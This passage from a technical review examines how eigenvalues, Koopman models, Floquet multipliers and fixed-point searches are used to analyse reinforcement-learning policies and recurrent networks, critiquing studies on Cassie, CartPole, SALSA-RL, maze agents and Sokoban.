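Li and colleagues conclude that the four motions are independent at low frequencies. The table supports this for sideways speed, height and turning, but forward speed clearly affects the other three. When forward speed varies, the typical error in height rises from 17% of the standard deviation to 46%, even at frequencies below 0.6 Hz.

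Li and colleagues also compared four policies on sideways speed. Three were well trained, with different rewards or network designs, and all three behaved linearly below the cutoff. The fourth was halfway through training, after 30 million samples with a new reward, and no linear model fitted it well. After 100 million samples, the same policy had become much more linear. They suggest that linearity could be a sign that training has converged, though they tested only one half-trained policy.

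The task may have encouraged linear behaviour, even though none of the rewards were for linearity. The policy was trained to follow commands, and a robot that followed them perfectly would have an output equal to its input, which is the simplest linear relation. A half-trained policy that can't yet follow commands would look less linear. If this explanation is right, we should expect similar results in other tracking tasks but not in tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Li and colleagues warn that the method may work only for systems that a suitable controller can make linear.

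The models were useful for planning. In a simulated course with obstacles and a low arch, a planner used them to choose Cassie's commands two seconds ahead, and a filter removed frequencies above 0.5 Hz. Planning was at least five times faster than with an earlier nonlinear model, and the robot avoided every obstacle in five runs. Because the models are not exact, the planner kept extra distance from obstacles, and a formal guarantee was left for future work.

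The eigenvalues describe how Cassie's speed and height respond to commands in recordings where nobody pushed the robot, so they can't be used to determine whether it will stay on its feet. A stable linear model recovers from any disturbance, however large, which means its basin of attraction is unlimited. A real walking robot can fall over, and a linear model fitted to successful walking can't represent that.

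### Making a nonlinear system linear

Most agents in reinforcement learning receive no commands from outside, so the model has to describe their states directly. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, fits linear models to agents on three standard tasks. The approach rests on the Koopman operator, which dates from 1931. Instead of following the state $x$, it follows functions of the state. If the system moves from $x$ to $F(x)$, the operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns a function $g$ into

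$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

This operator is linear even when $F$ is not, because applying it to a sum of two functions gives the sum of the results. For example, take the nonlinear system

$$x_1' = 0.9\,x_1, \qquad x_2' = 0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2,$$

where the prime marks the next time step. Add $x_1^2$ as a third variable. Its next value is $0.81\,x_1^2$, so the three variables together follow a linear rule:

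$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix}' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81 describe the system everywhere, whereas an ordinary Jacobian is reliable only near a fixed point.

In most systems, each added function requires further ones without end, so the modeller has to stop somewhere and accept an error. Dahdah and Forbes (2023) say in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation* that finding a practical set of functions is often a significant challenge. For some systems, such as the one-neuron pendulum policy, no finite set of continuous functions that tell the resting positions apart can give an exact linear model. This policy has several resting positions, and where the pendulum ends up changes abruptly when its starting state crosses the edge of a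 basin. In a linear model whose trajectories settle down, the end point depends linearly on the starting point, so it cannot change abruptly.

Redman uses earlier states as the additional functions, a technique called delay embedding. The vector $z_t$ combines the current state with several previous ones, and the model is

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t ,$$

where $u_t$ encodes the agent's action. Least squares chooses the two matrices that minimise

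$$\sum_t \big\| z_{t+1} - A z_t - B u_t \big\|^2$$

after a compression step that keeps only the strongest patterns in the data.

The tasks were CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging the free end of a two-link pendulum above a line) and LunarLander (landing a small craft gently between two flags). Redman trained 25 agents on each task with each of two common algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). At intervals during training, each agent ran 100 trials, and Redman fitted a single linear model to those 100 trials. The delay embedding used four delays on CartPole and five on the other two tasks.

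Two numbers summarise each model. One is the spectral radius of $A$, the size of its largest eigenvalue. The other is the rank of the controllability matrix,

$$\big[\,B,\; AB,\; A^2B,\; \dots,\; A^{n-1}B\,\big],$$

which counts the directions in which a sequence of actions can move $z$. Redman divides it by its maximum, so a value of 1 means that the actions can steer the model to any state.

Better agents generally had a higher rank on all three tasks. Redman describes them as more stable on CartPole and LunarLander but less stable on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing the free end upwards rather than balance anything. On Acrobot, A2C improved quickly at first, and its largest eigenvalue also changed quickly. PPO later overtook A2C and had a larger change in its largest eigenvalue.

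But the eigenvalue was lower for better agents on both LunarLander and Acrobot. Redman reads the lower values as greater stability on LunarLander and as a sign of transient behaviour on Acrobot. In a linear model, a smaller largest eigenvalue always means disturbances die out faster in the long run, so the label "less stable" for Acrobot comes from knowledge of the task, not from the eigenvalue.

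### A signal before the reward

The most practical result comes from CartPole. The median reward of the A2C agents hardly changed over the first 1,000 rounds of training, but late in that period the largest eigenvalue was falling and the rank was rising. Redman took this as a sign that the agents were still improving and trained A2C agents for another 1,000 rounds. The reward then started to rise and was much higher by round 1,600.

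A measure that shows learning before the reward does would help someone decide whether to continue a training run. The LunarLander results offer some further support, because A2C's two measures stopped improving early there and its agents stayed worse than those trained with PPO.

This is still one successful forecast, for one algorithm on one task. A2C agents might have improved after round 1,000 whatever the eigenvalues did. A proper test would take many runs with a flat reward and compare how often agents improve when the eigenvalues move and when they don't. It would also help to compare the eigenvalues with simpler signals, such as how far the pole swings in a typical trial.

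### Whose stability is it?

The model treats actions as outside inputs, so the eigenvalues of $A$ describe how two trajectories separate or converge when both receive the same sequence of actions. They are not the eigenvalues of the closed loop, where the agent would respond to a disturbance by acting differently.

*Dynamic mode decomposition with control* (Proctor, Brunton and Kutz, 2014) introduced the fitting method that Redman uses. In one of its examples, a variable follows $x' = 1.5x + u$ and a controller sets $u = -x$, so a state that starts at 4 goes to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A model fitted to the states alone has an eigenvalue of 0.5, which indicates a stable system. The paper's method also uses the inputs and the known strength of their effect, and it recovers 1.5, the eigenvalue of the unstable system without its controller. The method is designed to remove the controller's influence,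 but the 0.5 is what shows whether the policy stabilises the system.

Redman's setting is harder, because the fit must also estimate the effect of the actions. In the example, $u$ is always $-x$, so any model $x' = ax + bu$ with $a - b = 0.5$ reproduces the data exactly. The usual least-squares routine returns the solution with the smallest coefficients, $a = 0.25$ and $b = -0.25$. Its eigenvalue, 0.25, is neither that of the system alone nor that of the closed loop. Redman accepted only models with a low reconstruction error, but that test would not reject this model, because its error is zero.

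The agents that Redman studied choose from a short list of actions, so their actions are not an exact linear function of the state and the ambiguity is less severe, though some may remain. Dahdah and Forbes explain that feedback makes a system's inputs depend on its outputs, and that treating such inputs as independent biases the estimated model. The inputs in the Cassie study were commands that the experimenters chose without regard to what the robot was doing, so the study avoided this bias and its eigenvalues describe the robot and policy together.

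In CartPole, linearising the simulator's equations near the upright position shows that, with the actions fixed in advance, a small tilt grows by a factor of about 1.08 per step. This factor depends on gravity and the length of the pole, so training the policy doesn't change it. If the largest eigenvalue of $A$ changes during training, the agent may be visiting different states, its actions may depend on the state in a new way, or the compression step may be discarding different patterns. Such a change could be a useful sign of learning, but it doesn't measure a stability margin.

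The product $Bu$ causes another error. Suppose an action simply adds to the state, $x' = x + u$, and the model includes $x^2$. Then

$$(x + u)^2 = x^2 + 2xu + u^2,$$

and the term $2xu$ depends on the state and the action together, which $Az + Bu$ cannot represent. *Koopman meets input-output data* (2026) calls the resulting errors fundamental and explains that they prevent guarantees about the closed loop. Bilinear models, which include products of state and action, are a common alternative.

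Fitting the same recordings without the actions would give a model of the closed loop. Dahdah and Forbes estimate the closed loop and the uncontrolled system at the same time, using the controller's known equations. They tested this on a real rotary inverted pendulum, which would fall over without its controller. Their derivation assumes a linear controller, so it does not apply directly to a deep policy.

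### A matrix for the actions

In SALSA-RL, a method by Li and Maulik, the agent chooses each action by changing the previous one. The method computes eigenvalues from how these actions evolve and does not model the environment.

An autoencoder first learns to turn an action $a$ into a longer list of numbers $z$ and back again. For the pendulum, a single torque becomes three numbers. At each step, the agent encodes its previous action as $z_t$, and a network looks at the current state $s_t$ and produces a matrix $A_t$. The update is

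$$z_{t+1} = (I + A_t)\,z_t ,$$

and the decoder turns $z_{t+1}$ into the next action. The simulator limits this action to the allowed range, and the agent encodes the result again at the next step.

A standard algorithm such as soft actor-critic trains the network that produces $A_t$. Li and Maulik present the analysis as a diagnostic for pretrained agents, but in the training procedure they describe, an existing agent only supplies example actions for the autoencoder. The eigenvalues therefore describe a policy built in this form, so someone with a different deep network would have to train a new agent before using the analysis.

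SALSA-RL loses little performance on simple tasks. With various latent sizes, it averaged between −149 and −157 on the pendulum, against −147 to −169 for five standard algorithms, and it scored the full 1,000 points for balancing a pole on a cart. Li and Maulik also extended it to a simulated humanoid with 108 observations and 21 controls. With latent sizes of 32, 64 and 128, it scored 8,999, 9,390 and 9,170, which is 10% to 14% below the 10,447 scored by ordinary PPO.

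The paper's main measure, as defined in the text, is the spectral radius of $I + A_t$ at each moment, and values above 1 count as locally unstable. But the algorithm in the appendix and several figure captions leave out the identity matrix, which can give the opposite result. If $A_t = 0.1\,I$, the correct value is 1.1, which is unstable, but the spectral radius of $A_t$ alone is 0.1, which would count as stable. It is unclear which version the plots show.

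There is a deeper difficulty in that the agent's behaviour does not fix the matrix. Suppose the previous action corresponds to $z = (1, 0)$ and the next one to $(0.5, 0)$. Both of these updates produce it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two matrices have spectral radii of 0.5 and 3, yet the agent acts identically with either. Fewer matrices are possible when the same state can follow several different actions, because one matrix must then work for all of them. But the reward depends only on the actions, so training doesn't directly favour either matrix.

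### What the matrix leaves out

As Li and Maulik stress, their measure is not closed-loop stability, and the chain rule shows what is missing. Write the policy as $a_t = \pi(s_t, a_{t-1})$ and the environment as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The closed loop then has the combined state $(s_t, a_{t-1})$, and its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} f_s + f_a\,\pi_s & f_a\,\pi_a \\ \pi_s & \pi_a \end{pmatrix},$$

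where the subscripts mark derivatives. The matrix $I + A_t$ enters through $\pi_a$, the effect of the previous action on the next one. The physics, $f_s$ and $f_a$, plays no part in the SALSA-RL measure. Nor does $\pi_s$, the policy's response to the state, which does most of the work of keeping a pendulum upright.

A policy's actions can be stable while the system it controls is not. For example, a policy that always applies zero torque produces perfectly regular actions, but the pendulum falls over. Li and Maulik mention such policies, along with severe disturbances and hard limits on the motors, as cases in which stable actions do not imply a safe system.

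They compared the spectral radius with a simpler measure, the size of the change from one action to the next, and found a correlation of only 0.26 along one trajectory. They argue that the spectral radius is better because it is smoother and less sensitive to noise. The low correlation could equally mean that the spectral radius is a poor guide to how erratic the actions are, and one trajectory is not enough to decide.

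### Stability over a whole cycle

A spectral radius at one moment is also a poor guide to repeating motion such as walking, because the matrix changes throughout the cycle. Floquet analysis combines all the steps. If the Jacobians along a cycle of $T$ steps are $J_0, J_1, \dots, J_{T-1}$, a small disturbance is multiplied over one cycle by

$$\Phi = J_{T-1}\cdots J_1 J_0 .$$

The eigenvalues of $\Phi$ are the Floquet multipliers. If a multiplier is 0.5, a disturbance in the corresponding direction halves with every cycle. If its absolute value is above 1, the disturbance grows. For a limit cycle in continuous time, one multiplier is always 1, because a disturbance along the cycle only makes the motion run early or late. The cycle is stable if all the other multipliers have absolute values below 1.

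The discussion of the pendulum included two matrices that have only zero eigenvalues but together can multiply a disturbance by four. Applied in turn, they form a two-step cycle. The Floquet multipliers of this cycle are the eigenvalues of the matrices' product, 4 and 0. Because one multiplier is greater than 1, the cycle is unstable, even though the eigenvalues of each matrix alone give no sign of it. The logarithm of a multiplier divided by the cycle length is a Floquet exponent, the average growth rate per step, which here is $\ln 4 / 2 \approx 0.69$.

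Li and Maulik apply this calculation to the matrices $I + A_t$. In one test, they increased the pendulum's mass and the strength of gravity until the agent could no longer lift it, and the pendulum swung back and forth indefinitely. The exponents were 0.96 and $0.02 \pm 0.04i$, which they read as instability. An exponent of 0.96 means growth by a factor of 2.6 per step, or almost 15,000 in ten steps. Nothing in the actual motion grew like that, because the simulator limits every action and the agent encodes the limited action afresh, which keeps the growth from accumulating.

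The successful pendulum gave exponents of zero, which would mean that disturbances neither grow nor shrink. A pendulum that settles at the top and stays there must in fact be removing them. In both tests the exponents describe the chain of latent matrices, and Floquet multipliers for the physical motion would need the full Jacobian $J$ at each step. (The preprint also reports the Kreiss constant, the measure of temporary growth, but prints its formula upside down, and in that form it would be infinite for every matrix.)

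### The same value on different tasks

SALSA-RL's clearest success is on a lunar lander task in which the craft has to hover. Li and Maulik changed the usual task so that the craft earned a small reward for each step in the air and lost 300 points for touching the ground or leaving the area. In three of the four flights they show, the spectral radius fell as the craft steadied itself. In the other, it spiked into a strongly unstable region and the craft crashed. They report that such spikes consistently came several steps before a crash, while the craft's position and speed still looked normal.

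On other tasks, agents that were doing well had equally high values.

| Task | Spectral radius | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | above 1 during the swing-up, then below 1 | reached the top and stayed there |
| Hovering lander | rose far above 1 in one flight | crashed a few steps later |
| Pole on a cart | fluctuated around 1 | balanced for the whole run |
| Two-legged walker | well above 1 most of the time | walked successfully |
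| Humanoid | kept crossing 1 | scored 10–14% below ordinary PPO |

Li and Maulik attribute the differences to the demands of each task. A hovering craft should need smaller and smaller corrections, so growing ones are a bad sign. A pole on a cart needs constant small corrections, and a walker has to keep changing its actions as it alternates between its legs. This explanation is reasonable, but it requires the analyst to know what success looks like before interpreting the number. The same holds for Redman's results on Acrobot.

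An alarm with a fixed threshold of 1 would therefore stop a healthy walker almost immediately. Li and Maulik suggest watching whether the value moves steadily further above 1 over several steps, but they have not yet tested this as an alarm. They also do not establish how much warning the lander's spikes usually give or how many false alarms they would cause, so it is hard to say whether an operator could rely on the spikes.

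A direct experiment could show whether any of these eigenvalues carry over to the original system. In a simulator, one can save the complete state mid-run, copy it, change the copy slightly and let the original policy continue from both. The gap between the two runs shows how the disturbance grows or shrinks in the closed loop, without any fitted model. Cassie's forward model predicts that a small error in speed should eventually shrink by a factor of about 2.9 per second, and a gentle push in the simulator would test this within a few strides. Repeating the measurement along a long run, with the gap kept small, gives the largest Lyapunov exponent.

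## Do fixed points and limit cycles explain recurrent policies?

A recurrent policy updates its memory, the hidden state $h$, at every step with the new observation $x$, so that $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$. An agent that sees only the neighbouring squares of a maze needs such a memory, because two junctions can look alike. The memory often adds several hundred variables to the closed loop, so one has to search for the fixed points. In networks with one or two units, such as those fitted to animals' choices, one can find them by plotting the whole state space.

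### Searching for fixed points

Running a network until it settles finds its stable fixed points. It does not find saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others, because nearly every trajectory that approaches a saddle eventually leaves again. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, search for all kinds of fixed point at once by minimising

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|F(h, x) - h\big\|^2$$

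with the input $x$ held constant. (They write it for continuous time, where the rate of change replaces the step $F(h,x) - h$.) This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it is zero exactly at a fixed point. The search starts from many states that the network passes through in normal use and moves downhill from each. Some searches end where $q$ is small but not zero. These are slow points, where the state barely moves.

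The next step is to compute the Jacobian $\partial F/\partial h$ and its eigenvalues at each point. A disturbance along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ fades with a time constant of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|}$$

steps. For $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 1.4 steps, and for $\lambda = 0.99$ it is about 100. Directions with eigenvalues close to 1 can therefore hold information for a long time. Directions with eigenvalues above 1 carry the state away from the point, often towards one of two alternatives.

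Two units that excite each other are enough to remember one bit:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(W h_t + x_t), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without input, this network has three fixed points.

| Fixed point | Eigenvalues | Role |
|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.96) | 0.17 and 0.04 | stores +1 |
| (−0.96, −0.96) | 0.17 and 0.04 | stores −1 |
| (0, 0) | 2 and 0.5 | saddle between them |

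Near the saddle, any difference between the two units halves at each step, while their shared value doubles. The saddle acts as the threshold for rewriting the stored bit. If the network is storing −1 and both units receive a one-step input pulse of 1.90, the state almost reaches the saddle and then falls back to −1, whereas a pulse of 1.93 carries it just past the saddle and it goes on to +1.

A constant input changes the fixed points themselves. When it exceeds about 0.533, the lower stable point and the saddle merge and disappear, so the network can no longer store −1. At 0.54 that region has no fixed point, but the state still takes about 40 steps to pass through it. Sussillo and Barak call such a region a ghost, and a search for low values of $q$ finds it.

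They applied the method to a 1,000-unit network trained to store three bits. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. As they increased the size of a pulse, the state came closer to a saddle until the bit changed, as in the two-unit example.

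The method can also explain some repeating motion. One 200-unit network learned to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. Each oscillation had an unstable fixed point in its middle, and the imaginary part of that point's unstable eigenvalues closely matched the wave's frequency.

Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks whose inputs were either constant or brief pulses. They left the analysis of networks with continually changing inputs to later work. A policy's inputs usually keep changing, partly because of its own actions.

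### Memory inside a closed loop

Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, trained recurrent agents with 64 memory units to hold a pendulum upright. Some agents received only the angle and had to infer the velocity from memory. Their hidden states came to form a ring, which is a natural way to represent an angle. During training, a stable fixed point appeared in the memory and moved towards the state that represents the upright position. Across five training runs, the reward tended to be higher when the fixed point was closer to that state. An unstable fixed point for the hanging pendulum appeared later.

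The stability of these two points is the reverse of the physical pendulum's, which is unstable at the top and stable at the bottom. The fixed points in the memory therefore describe the agent's goal better than they describe the physics. They also don't establish that the agent keeps the pendulum up, because the search holds the observation constant. Consider a linear example in which $s$ is the state of the environment, $h$ is a single memory unit, and $c$ is how strongly the memory drives the motor:

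$$s_{t+1} = 1.2\,s_t - c\,h_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,h_t .$$

With $s$ held constant, the memory has an eigenvalue of 0.5 for every value of $c$, but the closed loop is stable only if $c$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Below that range, the motor is too weak to correct errors, and above it the agent overcorrects. Calculating a stability margin therefore requires the eigenvalues of the full two-by-two matrix.

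The same kind of search found nothing in a more complicated task. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues trained 14 agents to follow an odour to its source in a shifting wind, as flying insects do, and analysed the best five (*Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, 2021). Each agent received the wind velocity and the local odour concentration, and had a 64-unit memory.

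No fixed points were found in these networks. While the agent was tracking the plume, its hidden state followed a funnel-like path. When the agent had been without the odour for more than about a second, it flew in spirals or swung from side to side, and its hidden state went round a loop that resembled a limit cycle. Four of the five agents had both the funnel and the loop.

The eigenvalues were still informative about memory. For one agent, the longest time constant averaged 56.5 steps, or 2.3 seconds of flight, and the next longest was 13 steps. But Singh and colleagues computed these Jacobians with the input set to zero, meaning no wind and no odour, although a wind blows throughout every episode. In a network of this kind the Jacobian is

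$$J = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_{t+1}^2)\,W,$$

where $h_{t+1}$ depends on the input. A strong input pushes units towards −1 or 1, where tanh is flat, and so shortens the time constants. The values during actual flight may therefore differ.

### Loops in mazes and video games

The broadest evidence for limit cycles comes from Li and colleagues' study of policies with memory. Some of their agents had to cross randomly generated 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only the 3-by-3 block of squares around them. Others played games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels. The memory was a plain recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has learned switches that control what it keeps, or Mamba, a newer design with a fixed-size state. Li and colleagues trained some agents with PPO and others with evolution strategies, a form of random search.

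Each agent played the same level several times in a row. After each episode, the agent returned to the start but kept its memory, so it could use what it had learned about the level. After a few episodes, agents usually settled on one route and repeated it. Their hidden states then traced a closed loop, once per episode.

To test whether the loops were stable, Li and colleagues estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent by running pairs of slightly different copies of an agent for 1,000 steps. They show the results for a GRU in mazes and for a GRU and Mamba in the game Jumper. In all three, the estimates for trained agents were mostly negative, so the copies converged. The estimates for networks with random weights were positive.

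Larger disturbances to the hidden state also died out in most games, and the agent returned to its loop. But in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, some hidden states wandered for a long time before returning. In these games, the player has to keep reacting to enemies or other fish that move on their own, and the agent seldom sees the same sequence of images twice.

### Does the network produce the rhythm?

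A recurrent network's state can trace a closed loop even if the network cannot oscillate by itself. For example, the one-variable memory $h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + u_t$ decays to zero when $u = 0$. If $u$ alternates between 1 and 0, $h$ soon alternates between 4/3 and 2/3, whatever its starting value, so the oscillation comes entirely from the input.

Restarting an episode can also produce a repeating input, because an agent that repeats its route receives the same observations in the same order. Li and colleagues include this in their explanation. A memory is contracting if any two of its states move closer together when they receive the same input. Li and colleagues prove that a repeating input drives such a memory into exactly one repeating orbit, provided the memory stays within a region where it contracts.

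They argue from a further experiment that the loops are not just a product of the restarts. They recorded the observations from one successful route and fed them repeatedly to the same network, starting it from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of these runs settled into stable loops that did not match the agent's behaviour. In such a "ghost orbit", the network would choose actions that leave the recorded route, so in a real game it would not receive the same sequence of observations. Only a few clusters of loops produced the right actions, and random networks produced none.

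This is good evidence that training shapes the loop. It also means that the same memory, given the same sequence of observations, can stay in any of several orbits. A large enough disturbance might move an agent from a correct orbit into a wrong one, and the Lyapunov estimate, which uses tiny disturbances, would not detect this risk. The size of the correct orbit's basin of attraction matters here as much as it does for the pendulum.

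The maze also makes it easier for the two copies to converge. With only four possible moves, a tiny change in the memory will usually leave the chosen move unchanged, so both copies follow the same route and receive the same observations. The test then mainly measures how the memory responds to a shared input, rather than what happens after a disturbance large enough to cause a wrong turn.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between the beginning and end of a loop in the full hidden state and found it was only about $10^{-5}$, so the loops do close. The plots alone could not establish this, because they show only the two or three directions in which the hidden state varies most, and a spiral can look like a closed loop from one angle.

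Their eigenvalue analysis is weaker. At 50 successive points on the loop of one GRU agent in a maze, they computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of

$$g(h) = \tanh(W h + b) - h ,$$

and all of them had negative real parts. This formula leaves out the observations, which drive the loop in the first place. It also describes a plain recurrent network in continuous time, whereas a GRU has additional switches and updates in steps. An eigenvalue of −1.5 in a step-by-step system makes disturbances grow, but subtracting 1, as this formula does, gives −2.5, which counts as stable. And even correct eigenvalues at every point would not settle the matter, since stable steps can combine into an unstable cycle. The runs with two copies avoid all these problems.

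Li and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses the information in the loops. They copied the hidden state of an agent that had learned its way through a maze into an agent starting the same maze. With the copied state, agents needed about 50 steps to find and settle on a good route, compared with about 250 normally. The advantage remained when they randomized every direction of the hidden state except those most closely related to the route, and disappeared when they randomized only those directions.

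The transplanted memory clearly contains the route. But the loop describes an agent that has already solved the level, and most of the difficulty lies in the search before that. Li and colleagues leave that search for future work. They also expect that tasks without restarts may lead to fixed points or chaos instead of loops.

### When the fixed point keeps moving

Input can create patterns of activity that the fixed points don't reveal. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to switch at random between a few modes of output. Without input, every network they studied settled at a single fixed point. With random noise as input, the hidden state followed a closed orbit, whose radius grew with the variance of the noise. The state spent most of its time in slow regions, each corresponding to one output,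 and moved quickly between them.

The one fixed point does not reveal these regions, so linearising around it offers what Torre and colleagues call "limited insight". They learned more by starting many short noisy runs from different places and recording how long each stayed in the same mode. This method would also suit a policy, because it needs only a simulator and can use realistic observations.

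A recurrent network's fixed point can move even when its input is constant. The Continuous Thought Machine is a recurrent network that processes a single image over 50 internal steps. Besides the activity of its 4,096 neurons, it keeps a running record of which neurons have been active together. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, froze this record at various steps and searched for fixed points of the activity. The search found a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, and all of them were stable, with a median spectral radius of 0.15.

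When the record changes, however, the fixed point moves. The average distance from the network's activity to the current fixed point was 41.4, but the distance to the fixed point of the previous step was only 5.9. The network is always chasing a target that has just moved on, so its eigenvalues describe convergence to a point that it never reaches. (The moving fixed point did explain a wave of activity across the neurons that the network's designers had noticed.)

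The fixed points were also strongly non-normal, so disturbances could grow before they decayed. The largest possible growth in a single step had a median of 3.2 times and a maximum of 74 times. In a normal system with the same spectral radius of 0.15, every disturbance would shrink by at least 85% per step.

This network classifies images and does not control anything, but Hannagan's finding that it was also stable before training is relevant to the loops in mazes. Whether a random network contracts depends on its design and the scale of its weights, so the contrast Li and colleagues found between trained and random networks may not hold in general. A fairer test of what training adds would use random networks with several weight scales, including some that contract.

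### Large variations that do not matter

Plots of hidden states usually show the directions of greatest variation, on the assumption that these matter most. A result about weights gives reason to doubt this assumption. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units on two standard neuroscience tasks. In one task, the network receives two noisy signals and must add up the one that a separate cue selects.

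Fewer than ten directions accounted for over 95% of the variance in these networks' activity. But when the researchers rebuilt an example network's weight matrix from its directions of greatest variance, they needed 88 of the 100 to recover the original performance. Adding directions did not always help. In certain trials, a version with 60 directions chose correctly while the version with 61 chose incorrectly, because of a small change in the dynamics near the start of the trial.

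Krause and colleagues then ranked directions by how much removing each one changed the network's next step at states it visits. The top 15 directions were enough for the task. Most of the weight matrix was therefore unnecessary, but they could not tell which part from its variance. The ranking was much less useful when they chose the test states at random.

A small model may be enough to stand in for a recurrent policy, but compressing the weights by variance can remove the parts that matter. The transplant experiment in mazes is closer to the right test because it measured how each set of directions affected behaviour.

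### One task, several mechanisms

If all networks that learn a task develop the same fixed points, a small network could stand in for a large one without being a copy of it. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks on a few standard tasks and found that the fixed points and computations were largely the same across network designs, although the shapes traced by the hidden states varied a lot.

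Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the opposite, even with only two neurons. The task was to start at the point $(1, 0)$ and be at $(0, 1)$ at time 10. They trained 10,000 networks from random starting weights and found three kinds of solution: some networks had a stable fixed point near the target, others had a limit cycle that passed near it at the right moment, and in others the state passed through the target on its way to zero.

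The task doesn't favour any of these three kinds of network, because training checks the state only at time 10. If the run continues, the first kind stays near the target, the second keeps circling and the third goes to zero. Similarly, a return summed over episodes of limited length may not determine a policy's long-run behaviour.

Larger networks also differed. In one task, the network received two pulses separated by a variable delay and had to indicate which was stronger. Some networks stored the strength of the first pulse in a slow point, others in a limit cycle whose shape depended on the strength. Both kinds did well on the training data. When the pulses were stronger and the delays longer than in training, the output of a network with limit cycles began to oscillate.

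Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on each of three such tasks, reduced each network's behaviour to a small diagram, and found only a few different diagrams. They attribute the disagreement with the 2019 study to the choice of tasks and to their use of unfamiliar inputs. Both findings could be true, since some tasks may leave little choice of mechanism while others, especially those that depend on timing, allow several.

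Plain networks, GRUs and Mamba traced similar loops on the same video game level, but the level itself could explain the similarity without a universal structure. The level largely determines the best route, and the route determines the observations that drive the loop, so agents that play well will trace similar loops. A comparison on unfamiliar observations, like the one Turner and colleagues made, would be more informative.

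Before using one network as a stand-in for another, an engineer would therefore have to find the fixed points or cycles in both and check that the two networks respond the same way to inputs outside the training range.

### Networks with fixed points that one can calculate

A numerical search can miss fixed points, but for networks built from linear pieces, one can calculate them instead. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use networks in which most units are linear and only $P$ of them have a switch, which outputs zero for negative values. The on-or-off pattern of the switches divides the state space into at most $2^P$ regions. Within each region, the rule is exactly linear apart from a constant:

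$$z_{t+1} = A_r\,z_t + b, \qquad z_r^* = (I - A_r)^{-1}\,b .$$

The point $z_r^*$ is a fixed point of the network if it lies inside region $r$. Otherwise the region has none. The eigenvalues of $A_r$ apply until the state leaves the region.

Since each region can hold at most one isolated fixed point, a system with $Q$ fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions and at least $\log_2 Q$ switches, rounded up. The one-bit memory has three fixed points, so a network of this kind would need at least three regions and two switches to reproduce it. Some systems need more because they also need regions without fixed points to guide the state from one place to another.

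Networks close to the minimum are hard to train, so Tamura and Tanaka begin with a ten-switch network and replace switches with linear units, which merges neighbouring regions. They reject any replacement that would merge two regions with different fixed points. Then they retrain the smaller network, starting from the larger network's weights and using the larger network's behaviour as a guide.

| Task | Direct training succeeds | Reducing a larger network succeeds |
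|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras system | 0% | 15% |
| Two-bit memory | 48% | 92% |
| Three-bit memory | 29% | 78% |

The networks learned the Chua and Dadras systems, two standard examples of chaos with three variables, from recorded trajectories. A reduction counted as successful if it reached the minimal structure, which does not ensure that every fixed point is in the right place. The reduced networks placed about 99% of the fixed points correctly for the Chua system with three scrolls, but only 22% for the Dadras system. The larger Dadras networks had often misplaced these points already, and reduction cannot correct such errors.

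The method could produce a useful surrogate for a recurrent policy. One would record the policy's observations and hidden states, fit a network with switches to this data, reduce the network, and then calculate its fixed points for any constant observation. Tamura and Tanaka tested no policies, so we don't yet know whether this would work. As with distilled policies, a close fit would not guarantee that the surrogate's slopes match the policy's.

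### Reading a plan from the weights

Researchers have partly explained one recurrent agent in much more detail, mostly without using fixed points. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each laid out like the board. The agent updates them several times before every move.

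Several findings suggested that this kind of agent plans ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra processing steps at the start of a level improve the agent's results, and that this benefit appears within the first 70 million training steps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined whether the agent plans or just follows complicated rules of thumb, and found a representation of future moves in its memory.

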